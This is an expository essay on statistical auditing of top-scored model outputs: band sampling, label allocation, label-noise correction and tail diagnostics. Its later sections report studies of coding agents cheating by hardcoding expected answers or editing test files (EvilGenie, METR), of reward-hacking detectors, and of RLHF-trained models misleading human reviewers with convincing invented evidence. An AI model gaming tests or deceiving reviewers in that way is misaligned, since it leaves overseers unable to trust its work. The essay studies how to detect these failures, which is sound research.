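Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts with 100 outputs each, so the top one per cent is the highest-scored output for each prompt. If the team labels 500 outputs at random, about five will come from the top one per cent. If two of those five are errors, the estimated error rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%, which is too wide to tell whether most of the top outputs are wrong. If the team instead labels 200 of the top outputs and finds 80 errors, the estimate is again 40%, but the interval is about 33% to 47%.

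An error rate of 40% is bad news only if other outputs do better. The simplest comparison is with a middle band, such as ranks 0.45 to 0.55, using the same number of labels. With m labels in each band and error rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/m)

If the top band has 80 errors in 200 labels and the middle band has 40 in 200, the difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 4.5, so the 95% interval is about 11 to 29 points. With m labels per band, the standard error is at most √(1/(2m)), which is 5 points for 200 labels per band and 10 points for 50. A true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is at most 14 points with 200 labels per band and 28 with 50.

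Comparing the top with a middle band shows whether the top is worse than a typical output but, like tail excess, can miss a fall. Detecting a fall requires comparing the top with the band just below it, such as ranks 0.90 to 0.99.

The score bands should also match the planned selection method. Best-of-16, for example, usually picks a winner from below the top one per cent of scores. A team that uses it could draw 16 outputs per prompt, label only the winners and compare them with random outputs, which would directly measure the benefit of selection.

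### Which bands get the labels

Stratified sampling divides a pool into bands, samples each one separately and weights each band's average by its share of the pool. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried this on 19 question-answering systems. For each system, they revealed 250 of the 1,000 human verdicts on its answers. For one system, sampling from ten bands of an automatic score cut the mean squared error by two-thirds compared with random sampling.

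Neyman allocation is the standard rule for dividing labels among bands, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies it to model evaluation. Each band gets labels in proportion to N·σ, where N is the number of outputs in the band and σ is the standard deviation of their true values. Large, varied bands get the most labels, which makes the estimate of the overall average as precise as possible.

That is the wrong goal for an audit of the highest-scored outputs. Suppose 40% of outputs in the top 1% by score are wrong, compared with 10% in the next 9% and 20% in the bottom 90%. The table shows the results of using 600 labels, with standard errors in percentage points.

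| Allocation | Top 1% | Next 9% | Bottom 90% | SE, overall error rate | SE, top minus next 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 6 | 54 | 540 | 1.6 | 20.4 |
| Neyman | 8 | 41 | 551 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Equal thirds | 200 | 200 | 200 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Upper bands only | 300 | 300 | 0 | unknown | 3.3 |

Neyman allocation gives the top band eight labels because errors there hardly affect the overall average. A comparison of two bands doesn't weight them by size, so the ideal split is proportional to σ alone. Here that means 372 labels for the top band and 228 for the next, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. An equal split is nearly as good and doesn't require guessing the error rates.

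Liu, Zou and colleagues found a similar conflict between goals. Moving labels to bands where an automatic score suggested more variation made the average more accurate for 13 of the 19 systems. But it identified the best system less often, in 97.2% of repetitions compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation.

The same experiment shows how allocation can go wrong at the top. In one system's highest-scored band, only 77% of the answers were good, but their automatic scores were close to 1. The allocation rule treated those scores as probabilities that the answers were good, so it cut the band's quota from 25 labels to five. The mean squared error of the system's average rose by 72%. A rule that uses the scores to decide where labels are unnecessary will assign fewer labels to high-scored mistakes, which an audit of the top needs to find.

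Labels meant to correct training need another allocation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained a model on coding problems with a weak test that it could cheat. The training method compares answers to the same prompt as a group, so cheating earns the largest reward when few other answers in the group pass. Strict checks on the groups with the fewest passing answers drove cheating close to zero in three runs. Checks on random groups used about twice as many labels and left it at 36% to 52%. Labels from the groups with the fewest passes would not give the overall cheating rate without a further correction, because those groups are not typical.

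### Recovering totals for the whole pool

The correction is to weight each labelled output by the inverse of its chance of selection, a method known as Horvitz-Thompson estimation. With 200 labels in each band of the example, an output in the top one per cent has a one-in-five chance of selection and stands for 5 outputs. An output in the next band stands for 45, and one in the bottom band stands for 450. If the labels reveal 80, 20 and 40 errors, the estimated total is

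80 × 5 + 20 × 45 + 40 × 450 = 19,300

This is 19.3% of the pool. The unweighted error rate among the labels is 140 out of 600, or 23.3%, which is too high because the top is heavily overrepresented among the labels.

The weights are right on average as long as every selection probability is above zero, but very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures an extreme case, failures that occur as rarely as a few times in 100,000 outputs. Its weighted estimates were far above the true rate when one rare failure turned up and accounted for the whole estimate, and far below it in other cases. Fixed quotas by band avoid this, since every output in a band has the same weight.

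### No errors, shared prompts and many tasks

If 200 labels in the top band reveal no errors, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. The "rule of three" gives a better limit. If the band's error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in m labels is (1 − p)^m, which equals 5% when p is about 3/m. With 200 clean labels, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of outputs in the band are wrong. With only five, the approximation is poor, and the exact limit is 45%.

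For two-sided intervals, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds roughly two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before calculating. Zero errors in 200 labels then gives an upper limit of about 2.3%. Either limit applies to the band as a whole. In a larger pool, 200 random labels from the top 1% would include only about two outputs from the top 0.01%, so they could easily miss a fault confined to those ranks.

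These formulas also assume that the labels are independent. Outputs for the same prompt usually aren't, because a hard prompt tends to produce many wrong answers. If a team labels k outputs per prompt and their errors have correlation ρ, M labels are worth only about

M/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten outputs from each of 20 prompts and ρ = 0.5, 200 labels are worth about 36. Labelling one output per prompt in each band avoids the problem. If that isn't possible, the team can calculate the interval by resampling whole prompts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did the equivalent with comments on 82 scientific papers, resampling papers rather than pairs of comments.

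When comparing bands, however, it helps to use the same prompts in both, since a prompt's difficulty then largely cancels out. When the team compares the top band with the middle one, a correlation of 0.3 between the two errors would reduce the standard error from 4.5 points to 3.8. The team has to calculate the standard error from the difference for each prompt, because the formula for two independent samples would overstate it.

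Testing many tasks creates false alarms. Gui and colleagues ran 70 tests, one for each of their 65 pairings and five for the rule that favours long answers. At a 5% significance level, three or four of these tests would give a false alarm if there were nothing to find. They therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/70, and counts the first k results as findings. If the tests are independent, false alarms make up at most 5% of findings on average.

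The correction doesn't make up for having too few labels. A team that spreads 600 labels evenly over ten tasks, with two bands per task, has 30 labels per band, and the standard error of each difference between bands could be as high as 13 points. Spending the labels on two or three important tasks, chosen in advance, would be more informative.

### Can cheap predictions stretch the labels?

Several methods combine a few true labels with a prediction for every output. The predictions might come from a judge, a language model that estimates the chance that each output is correct. A raw proxy score must be converted to the same scale as the labels before it can be used as a prediction.

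Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average in two steps:

estimate = average prediction over the pool − average of (prediction − label) over the labelled outputs

The subtraction removes the judge's average bias, so the estimate is valid even if the judge is poor. The interval's width depends mainly on how much the difference between prediction and label varies. If the judge is nearly always right, that variation is small and a few labels can give a narrow interval. The basic version requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample from the same population as the rest, and the judge must not have been trained on those labels.

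An audit of the top could easily violate the first condition. The method is valid for the top only if the labels used for the correction come from the top. Suppose a judge overstates correctness by 4 points across the pool but by 35 points in the top one per cent, where it predicts 95% and the truth is 60%. A team that measured the bias with labels from the whole pool would correct the 95% only to 91%.

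How much it helps within the band depends on how well the judge separates good outputs from bad there. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the predictions by a weight λ. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and a well-chosen λ never does worse than the labels alone. If the correlation between predictions and labels is ρ, the best λ reduces the variance by at most a fraction ρ². At that limit, 200 labels would give as precise an estimate as about 220 labels alone if ρ is 0.3, and about 390 if ρ is 0.7.

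The score that defined the band is unlikely to provide such a correlation, because outputs in the band have almost the same rank, and near a fall the higher-scored ones may be worse. Even over whole pools, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5% once they had sampled from ten score bands. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared language-model judges with workers' ratings. It found no consistent gain over human labels alone, and the intervals were wider at every budget it tried. A judge with different evidence, such as one that runs the code, has a better chance of helping.

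*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) selects test items to label with probability proportional to their expected loss, then reweights the results to remove the bias from uneven sampling. This took about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. The expected loss comes from a surrogate, a second model that estimates where the tested model fails. The tested model's own uncertainty underestimated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude, but a group of separately trained models caught most of them.

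*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a surrogate can be smaller than the model under test and needs no updating as labels arrive. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the earlier method to longer, free-form answers, where it failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. Some answers that the surrogate rated as easy were hard for the tested model, and their large weights made the estimates unstable.

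Their alternative has a small model answer each question ten times and groups questions by how much those answers disagree. It saved 23% of labels on average, partly because its allocation rule is cautious. The rule adds 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so no group's sampling rate is more than five-thirds of another's.

Active statistical inference, from Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combines both ideas. The team labels output i with probability πᵢ and averages the following quantity over the pool, where fᵢ is the prediction and Rᵢ the true value:

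fᵢ + (Rᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ if the team labels output i, and fᵢ if it doesn't

The best πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. In the most favourable case, the method needed less than a fifth as many labels as sampling without predictions.

Sampling by the judge's uncertainty can fail at the top if the judge is confidently wrong there. In the pool of 100,000 outputs, an average of 500 labels means that πᵢ averages 0.005. Suppose the judge is sure that all 1,000 outputs in the top one per cent are correct, which lowers their πᵢ to 0.002, but 400 of them are wrong. The team would label two of these outputs on average and would have a 45% chance of finding no errors. If it found one, that error would count as 500, which is more than the true total of 400.

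Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing the rule with uniform sampling. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture so that, with enough data, the estimate of the overall average is no worse than under either rule alone. But in the example, an equal mixture would still place only three or four labels in the top one per cent, and purely uniform sampling would place only five. The top needs its own quota first, and a team could then use any of these methods within it.

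Liu, Zou and colleagues found that even for overall averages, the robust method did better than the simpler design, plain sampling from ten score bands, for only four of 19 systems, though it did better than its own uniform version for 18.

### A threshold chosen too late

An audit can exaggerate how much errors concentrate at the top if the team decides where the top begins after seeing the labels. Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong at every rank. The team labels 20 outputs in each of ten narrow bands near the top and reports the band with the most errors. On average, about 34% of the labeled outputs in that band will be wrong. A fresh sample from the same band would give about 20%.

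Stopping as soon as the results look bad has a similar effect. The team can avoid both problems by fixing its bands and sample sizes in advance. If it doesn't know which band to measure, it can use half its labels to choose one and the other half to measure it, as in the split-half audit.

Running a small pilot and sending later labels wherever it found variation can bias the estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues tried this with a fifth of the budget. When they averaged the pilot labels with the later ones, their 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 91% of repetitions, depending on the system. A band whose pilot labels happen to agree gets few further labels, so the pilot labels keep much of their weight in the band's average. An alternative calculation removed the bias, but it raised the mean squared error by 19% even when the quotas stayed proportional. *Prediction-Powered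 LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered evaluation methods also assume that earlier labels don't affect which items are labeled next.

### When the labels are wrong

Labellers miss some errors and flag some good outputs. Let c be the share of wrong outputs that they catch and w the share of correct outputs that they wrongly flag. If the true error rate is e, the observed rate is

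observed = c·e + w·(1 − e)

With c = 80% and w = 10%, a true rate of 40% appears as 38% and a true rate of 20% appears as 24%. The difference between the bands shrinks from 20 points to 14, because noise multiplies it by c − w. Lee and colleagues reverse the bias with a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

e = (observed − w)/(c − w)

The correction restores the rates to 40% and 20% but increases sampling error. With 200 labels per band, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points, compared with 4.5 for perfect labels.

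That figure assumes c and w are known, but measuring them also takes labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge catches 70% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of correct ones and marks 30% of all answers as correct. Even with unlimited judged answers, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human labels to measure the judge's error rates. Correcting with very few labels can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for one kind of item in a film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

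The correction also assumes that c and w are the same everywhere, which is doubtful at the top. A wrong output with a very high score may look right to people for the same reasons that the proxy scored it highly. Suppose the true error rates are 40% in the top band and 20% in the middle, and labellers catch only half the errors in the top band but still catch 80% in the middle. The observed rates are then 26% and 24%. Correcting both with c = 80% gives 23% and 20%, so the 20-point gap looks like a 3-point gap.

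The remedy is to measure label errors separately in each band. The team gets a second, more reliable verdict on a random sample of the band's labelled outputs, then adds the average change to the band's original error rate. This is prediction-powered inference with the ordinary label as the prediction. It doesn't require c and w to be equal across bands, but the second verdict must be trustworthy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that checking a judge against imperfect human labels measures its agreement with the humans, not with the truth.

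### A plan for 600 labels

The plan below is for the pool of 1,000 prompts with 100 outputs each, and it counts each recheck as one label.

1. Write down the bands, the sample sizes and the size of fall that would change how the proxy is used.
2. Pick 200 prompts at random. For each, label the highest-scored output and one random output with a rank between 0.90 and 0.99. This takes 400 labels.
3. For 100 of those prompts, also label one random output from the bottom 90%.
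4. Recheck 50 random outputs from the top band and 50 from the band below it, using a panel of experts or a stricter test. Include outputs that passed the first time as well as those that failed.

Labellers should see the outputs in random order, without scores or earlier verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a form that displayed a judge's verdict, and acknowledges that this pulls labellers towards the verdict.

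Suppose the true error rates are again 40%, 10% and 20%, and labellers catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of good outputs. In the first round, they should flag about 76 of the 200 top outputs (38%) and 34 of the 200 just below (17%). The 50 rechecks at the top should include about four missed errors and three false alarms. Correcting for these adds a net one error per 50 outputs, or two percentage points, which raises the top band's estimated error rate from 38% to 40%. The same correction lowers the estimate for the band just below from 17% to about 10%.

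The estimated fall is therefore 30 points. Its standard error is about 7 points, without counting any reduction from sharing prompts, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 16 to 44. This is enough to conclude that the curve falls and that the team should limit n or repair the proxy.

The team uses the 100 labels from the bottom 90% to estimate tail excess. It can correct them with c and w from the rechecks, but this is less reliable because none of the rechecks are in that band. Tail excess is about −21 points, with a standard error of roughly 9. The top is therefore probably worse than a random pick, but the estimate is too imprecise to show by how much.

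The plan has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 20 points, but it could miss smaller falls. Using 400 error-free labels would give the same chance of detecting an 11-point fall. If a reliable test suite supplies the labels, the team can skip the rechecks and label 250 outputs in each of the two upper bands, which reduces the standard error to 3.6 points.

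## What have people and stricter tests found on rechecking?

Few researchers have sampled a language model's outputs by score and had experts check each band. More often, researchers have applied increasingly strong selection and asked people to judge the results. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of models to write short summaries of Reddit posts, using KL penalties of different strengths against the same reward model. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with those the posters had written themselves.

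Light optimization produced summaries that labellers liked better. With heavier optimization, their preference fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually actual and predicted preference became negatively correlated. The labellers compared whole models, so the experiment shows that preference declined but not how true value varied with score among one model's outputs.

Length was one source of error. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A proxy with this bias will tend to rank padded summaries too high.

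The labellers also judged best-of-n selections made with ROUGE, an older measure based on how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from models trained only on example summaries, but on about 50% of pairs from a model trained with human feedback. Nobody had optimized that model against ROUGE, so a proxy can lose accuracy on better outputs even if they weren't selected to exploit it.

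### Molecules from the whole range of scores

Drug discovery allows a more direct measurement. A docking program fits a molecule into a cavity in a protein and estimates how tightly it would bind. This estimate is the proxy score. The label comes from a laboratory test, and someone has to make the molecule before it can be tested.

In 2019, chemists docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, then made and tested 549 of them. They divided the scores into 12 bands and tested 35 to 121 molecules from each. In the best-scoring bands, 22% to 26% of the molecules bound to the receptor. The rate fell to 12% in the middle of the range and to zero in the three lowest bands.

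About three-quarters of the top-scored molecules therefore failed. If the chemists had tested only those, they could not have told whether the score was useful, because a 75% failure rate might have been normal for the whole library. They also tested lower-scored bands, which let them estimate that about 453,000 molecules in the library, or 0.33%, would bind. A top-scored molecule was roughly 70 times as likely to bind as a random one, and tail excess was about +24 points. At the upper end of the chemists' margin of error, just over a million molecules would bind, which is still only 0.75% of the library.

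The curve seemed to level off near the top, but with 47 molecules in the best band, the standard error was about six points, so the chemists could easily have missed a moderate fall.

### Artefacts in larger libraries

A fall did appear when libraries grew. In a 2023 analysis of screens with up to 1.7 billion molecules, the scores of the 5,000 best molecules improved steadily with the logarithm of library size, but the single best score improved faster. Inspection showed that the molecules at the very top ranked there because of flaws in the scoring. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against a receptor called σ2, more than 98 of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Such artefacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000.

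The fault therefore mainly affected the top one in 13,000, and a random sample from the top one per cent would include very few of those.

Larger libraries have more artefacts among their top-scored molecules. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact with an extreme score, a library of a million contains ten of them and a library of a billion contains 10,000. A chemist who tests the top 100 would waste ten tests on the smaller library and all 100 on the larger one. Small trial screens rarely contain an artefact, and different proteins produced different kinds, so fixing one flaw does little to prevent others. The chemists suggested spreading the 100 tests over five ranges of rank, from the top 100 down to the top million. In simulations of large libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts among the tested molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

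A molecule that looks like an artefact on inspection must be tested in a laboratory to show that it doesn't work. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports such a test. The researchers rescored top-ranked molecules with methods that make different approximations, and flagged those whose new scores were inconsistent with the old ones. They then made and tested 128 high-ranking molecules intended to block AmpC, a bacterial enzyme. None of the 39 flagged molecules had a detectable effect, but 57% of the 89 others did. Zero successes in 39 tests gives 95% confidence that the success rate among such flagged molecules is below about 7%.

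The comparison with unflagged molecules makes this result convincing. Most molecules fail against most proteins, so 39 failures alone would have been weak evidence that the flagging method works. The researchers chose the mix of flagged and unflagged molecules, so the 39 failures don't show how common artefacts are near the top of the ranking.

Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a blog post about the work, reports that the same approach also did well on an earlier set of more than 1,400 tested molecules, flagging 268, of which 262 were inactive. Results in the new experiment varied with the choice of second method. One alternative found at most 24 artefacts and wrongly flagged nine working molecules, while another found 37 and wrongly flagged none. The laboratory test also had a known weakness, because molecules that clump together can appear to block AmpC. The researchers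 checked the ten most potent molecules for clumping and found it in one.

Estimating the success rate reliably also took many tests. The 2019 team had made only 44 molecules for AmpC, of which five worked (11%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 25%). *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports tests of 1,521 molecules from a much larger screen against the same type of enzyme. When the researchers drew smaller samples from these results, the success rate stabilized only once the samples reached several hundred molecules.

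In that larger set, success rates rose steadily as docking scores improved, so artefacts had not reversed the overall trend. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* includes a similar analysis of 1,293 high-ranking AmpC molecules, 247 of which worked. A randomly chosen working molecule had a better docking score than a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time. The figures for two newer AI methods were 68% and 61%, so rescoring with a newer model is not necessarily better than using the original score.

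### When every top output has the same score

Some proxies have no top one per cent to sample. A program that passes every visible test gets the same full mark as every other program that passes, so the important quantity is the error rate among passes. Suppose a share q of outputs pass, and that a share a of the passing outputs and a share b of the failing ones are actually good. If best-of-n picks at random among tied outputs, then

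V(n) = a − (a − b)(1 − q)ⁿ

If passing outputs are better than failing ones, this rises towards a and then levels off. Extra draws help find a passing output but can't help choose between two that pass.

METR's studies of AI-written software provide estimates of *a*. In a small study, *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but none of the 15 submissions that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge into the project.

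METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used more tasks and better-qualified reviewers. Five AI models wrote patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks fixes to open-source software with automated tests. Four maintainers, who help decide what goes into these projects, reviewed 296 of the AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

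The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a good patch had a sizeable chance of rejection. METR's figures imply that they accepted about 37% of the AI patches that had passed. To allow for noise in the reviews, METR divides the AI rate by the human rate, and concludes that roughly half of the passing AI patches would not be merged.

This adjustment is the Rogan-Gladen correction with one extra assumption. The observed rejection rate is 63%, and the reviewers wrongly reject w = 32% of good patches. If they catch every bad patch, so that c = 100%, the true error rate is

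e = (0.63 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32) ≈ 46%

If they catch only 80% of bad patches, the same observations imply that nearly two-thirds are bad. The study used human patches to measure false alarms but had no comparable set of known bad patches to measure c. The baseline of 47 human patches is also small. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and that uncertainty alone could put the 46% estimate anywhere from a third to just over a half.

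The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the issue or damaged other code, and others only for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. A team that cares only whether code works would count fewer errors. METR still found a large gap between test results and human verdicts when it counted a patch as good if reviewers thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

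The tests overstated how many patches were good, but choosing a patch that passed was still far better than choosing one at random. The remaining 31 patches had failed the tests, and among the 27 issues they covered, the maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may have a different error rate.

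### Held-out tests and model judges

Rechecking takes a lot of maintainers' time, so a method that needs less of it would be useful. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared human review, language-model judges and tests hidden from the agent. The researchers gave three coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder that contained most of the tests, so it could cheat by copying expected answers into its program or by editing the test file. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

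The table covers the 145 problems with sound tests. A heuristic program here is one that handles the tested cases without solving the general problem, for example by returning 0 for every large input. The counts come from the paper's percentages.

| Agent | Passed visible tests | Then failed a held-out test | Passed all tests with a heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 70 | 6 | 3 |
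| Codex (GPT-5) | 114 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 92 | 1 | 0 |

The held-out tests caught nine of the 12 programs known to be wrong. The other three passed because the held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the error rate was about 13% for Claude Code and under 2% for the other two. It depended heavily on which model wrote the code, as in the MBPP+ audit.

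The value of a held-out test also depends on what the team wants to find. Four of the nine programs that failed were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. These failures count as errors if the team is measuring correctness, but as false alarms if it is trying to catch cheating.

Language-model judges were better at identifying cheating. GPT-5 checked 308 submissions from Claude Code and Codex, using each problem and the finished program. It caught 10 of the 12 cases of cheating that human reviewers had confirmed and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The human reviewers mostly looked at cases that a judge or an automatic check had flagged, 27 in all, so cheating that every method missed would not appear in these figures.

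Longer tasks seem harder to judge than short contest programs. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which 18 of 789 attempts involved cheating. METR's judge also missed 16.7% of cheating attempts, but it wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest ones, compared with 1% in *EvilGenie*. At those rates, it would flag about 50 of the 789 attempts, but only 15 of those would involve cheating. When cheating is rare, a judge is more useful for choosing which attempts people should review than for estimating an error rate directly.

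Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a wider range of material in *RH-Detect*. They combined 11 public datasets of cheating and honest behaviour, then had six language models judge 5,021 examples. The best model gave a random cheating example a higher suspicion score than a random honest one about 96% of the time. At a common threshold, the share of honest examples wrongly flagged ranged from 2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35% for GPT-5 Nano.

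The four strongest judges tested on every dataset were 11 to 16 points less accurate on records of agents using tools over many steps than on short answers. Most of the drop came from missed cheating, as the share the judges caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The two kinds of dataset also differed in length, format and type of cheating, so the number of steps may not be the cause. Still, a team that tested a judge on short answers and then used it to recheck an agent's work would probably underestimate the judge's errors.

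A stricter test can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI points out that tests taken from software projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. The tests for the remaining nine *EvilGenie* problems had faults of this kind. Some accepted only one of several valid outputs, and others broke the rules in the problem statement.

On those nine problems, the three agents produced 13 submissions that passed the visible tests, and eight of them involved cheating. On the 145 sound problems, only three of 276 passing submissions did. Nine problems are a small sample, but the mechanism is clear. When a faulty test rejects correct programs, most of those that still get full marks may have cheated, so errors concentrate at the top even if the agent seldom cheats elsewhere. Three of the eight cheating submissions also passed the held-out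 tests.

### When reviewers are misled

Most of these methods are measured against human verdicts, but people can make the same mistakes as a proxy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers used 250 questions per task and didn't tell reviewers whether an output came from the model before or after training. The reading task had two versions, one using a general reward model trained on chatbot preferences and the other using one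 trained on judgements of similar arguments.

| Task | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, so the higher approval did not reflect better work. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, more often than if they had guessed at random.

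After training, the reading model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence for wrong answers was more convincing. The programming model's training rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, its wrong programs were harder to read, and many passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the reviewer's first test.

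Most reviewers became less accurate, including 90% of those in the programming task, but they hadn't become lazier. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

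In the task-specific reading experiment, c, the share of errors that reviewers catch, fell from 59% to 35%. If c differed that much between ordinary and top-scored outputs, then, ignoring false alarms, reviewers would measure about the same error rate in top-scored outputs with a true rate of 40% as in ordinary outputs with a true rate of 24%. The experiment compared models before and after training, not high-scored and low-scored outputs from one model, so best-of-n might reduce c by less. It is still likely to reduce c whenever the proxy learned from the judgements of similar reviewers.

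Several remedies are possible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Blinding, as in METR's study, stops reviewers from judging a patch by its author. But wrong answers can still persuade blinded reviewers, as they did in the reading and programming tasks.

More time should help reviewers, at least with reading. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. The researchers treated the pooled judgement of three to five people with no time limit as the correct answer. They didn't test how much accuracy reviewers would have gained from extra time, or whether experts would have done better. The task-specific reward model had also learned from people who judged without a time limit, but this didn't protect the proxy.

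Training can correct reviewers' misunderstandings about what counts as good. In an earlier project, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers considered poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%), though both groups could still be making the same mistake.

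A team can also measure c by mixing outputs with known errors into the review, but it is hard to find errors that are as difficult to spot as the real ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a detection method based on a model's internal activity. The method had achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the programs from their own experiment. Planted errors could similarly mislead a team about how well its human reviewers catch real ones. The team would get a more realistic estimate from natural errors that an independent check has exposed, such as those in programs that pass a reviewer's few tests but fail a suite of 34.

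## Can the scores alone give warning?

Labels are expensive and reviewers miss errors, so a warning from the scores alone would be useful. Without labels, a team can work out how quickly high scores become rare. This rate matters in theory because, if the scores' errors are heavy-tailed, selecting higher and higher scores eventually returns outputs of only average quality. But the scores don't show which high-scored outputs are good and which were scored too high.

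### Judging the shape of a tail

The simplest tool is a probability plot, which shows each score against the value a normal distribution would have at the same rank. Normal scores fall on a straight line. If the right-hand end curves upward, the highest scores are further out than a normal distribution would put them. An exponential tail also curves upward on this plot, so identifying a heavy tail takes a second plot, against exponential values. On that plot, an exponential tail is straight, a lighter tail bends down, and a heavy tail keeps getting steeper. Each of the last few points on either plot is a single output, so one outlier can change how the tail looks.

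The Hill estimator reduces the tail to a number. Write x₁ for the highest score, x₂ for the next, and so on, and use the top k:

H = (1/k) Σ log(xᵢ / xₖ₊₁)

If the share of scores above x falls as 1/xᵃ, then H estimates 1/a. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, H should be about 0.33. The standard error of H is roughly H/√k, so a small k gives a noisy estimate. A large k brings in ordinary scores that don't follow the tail's pattern. Analysts usually plot H against k and look for a stretch where H stays level. Without such a stretch, the plot provides no evidence of a heavy tail.

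The Hill estimator assumes that scores have a meaningful zero, which reward model scores don't. For normal scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the estimate H from the top one per cent is about 0.13. Adding 10 to every score reduces H to about 0.03, although the order of the scores and the gaps between them stay the same.

Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution avoids this problem, because it uses only distances above a threshold:

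1. Choose a threshold t and subtract it from each of the k scores above it.
2. Find the ξ and σ that best fit these excesses, using the formula P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).
3. Repeat with higher thresholds, and use the lowest one above which ξ stays stable within its margin of error.

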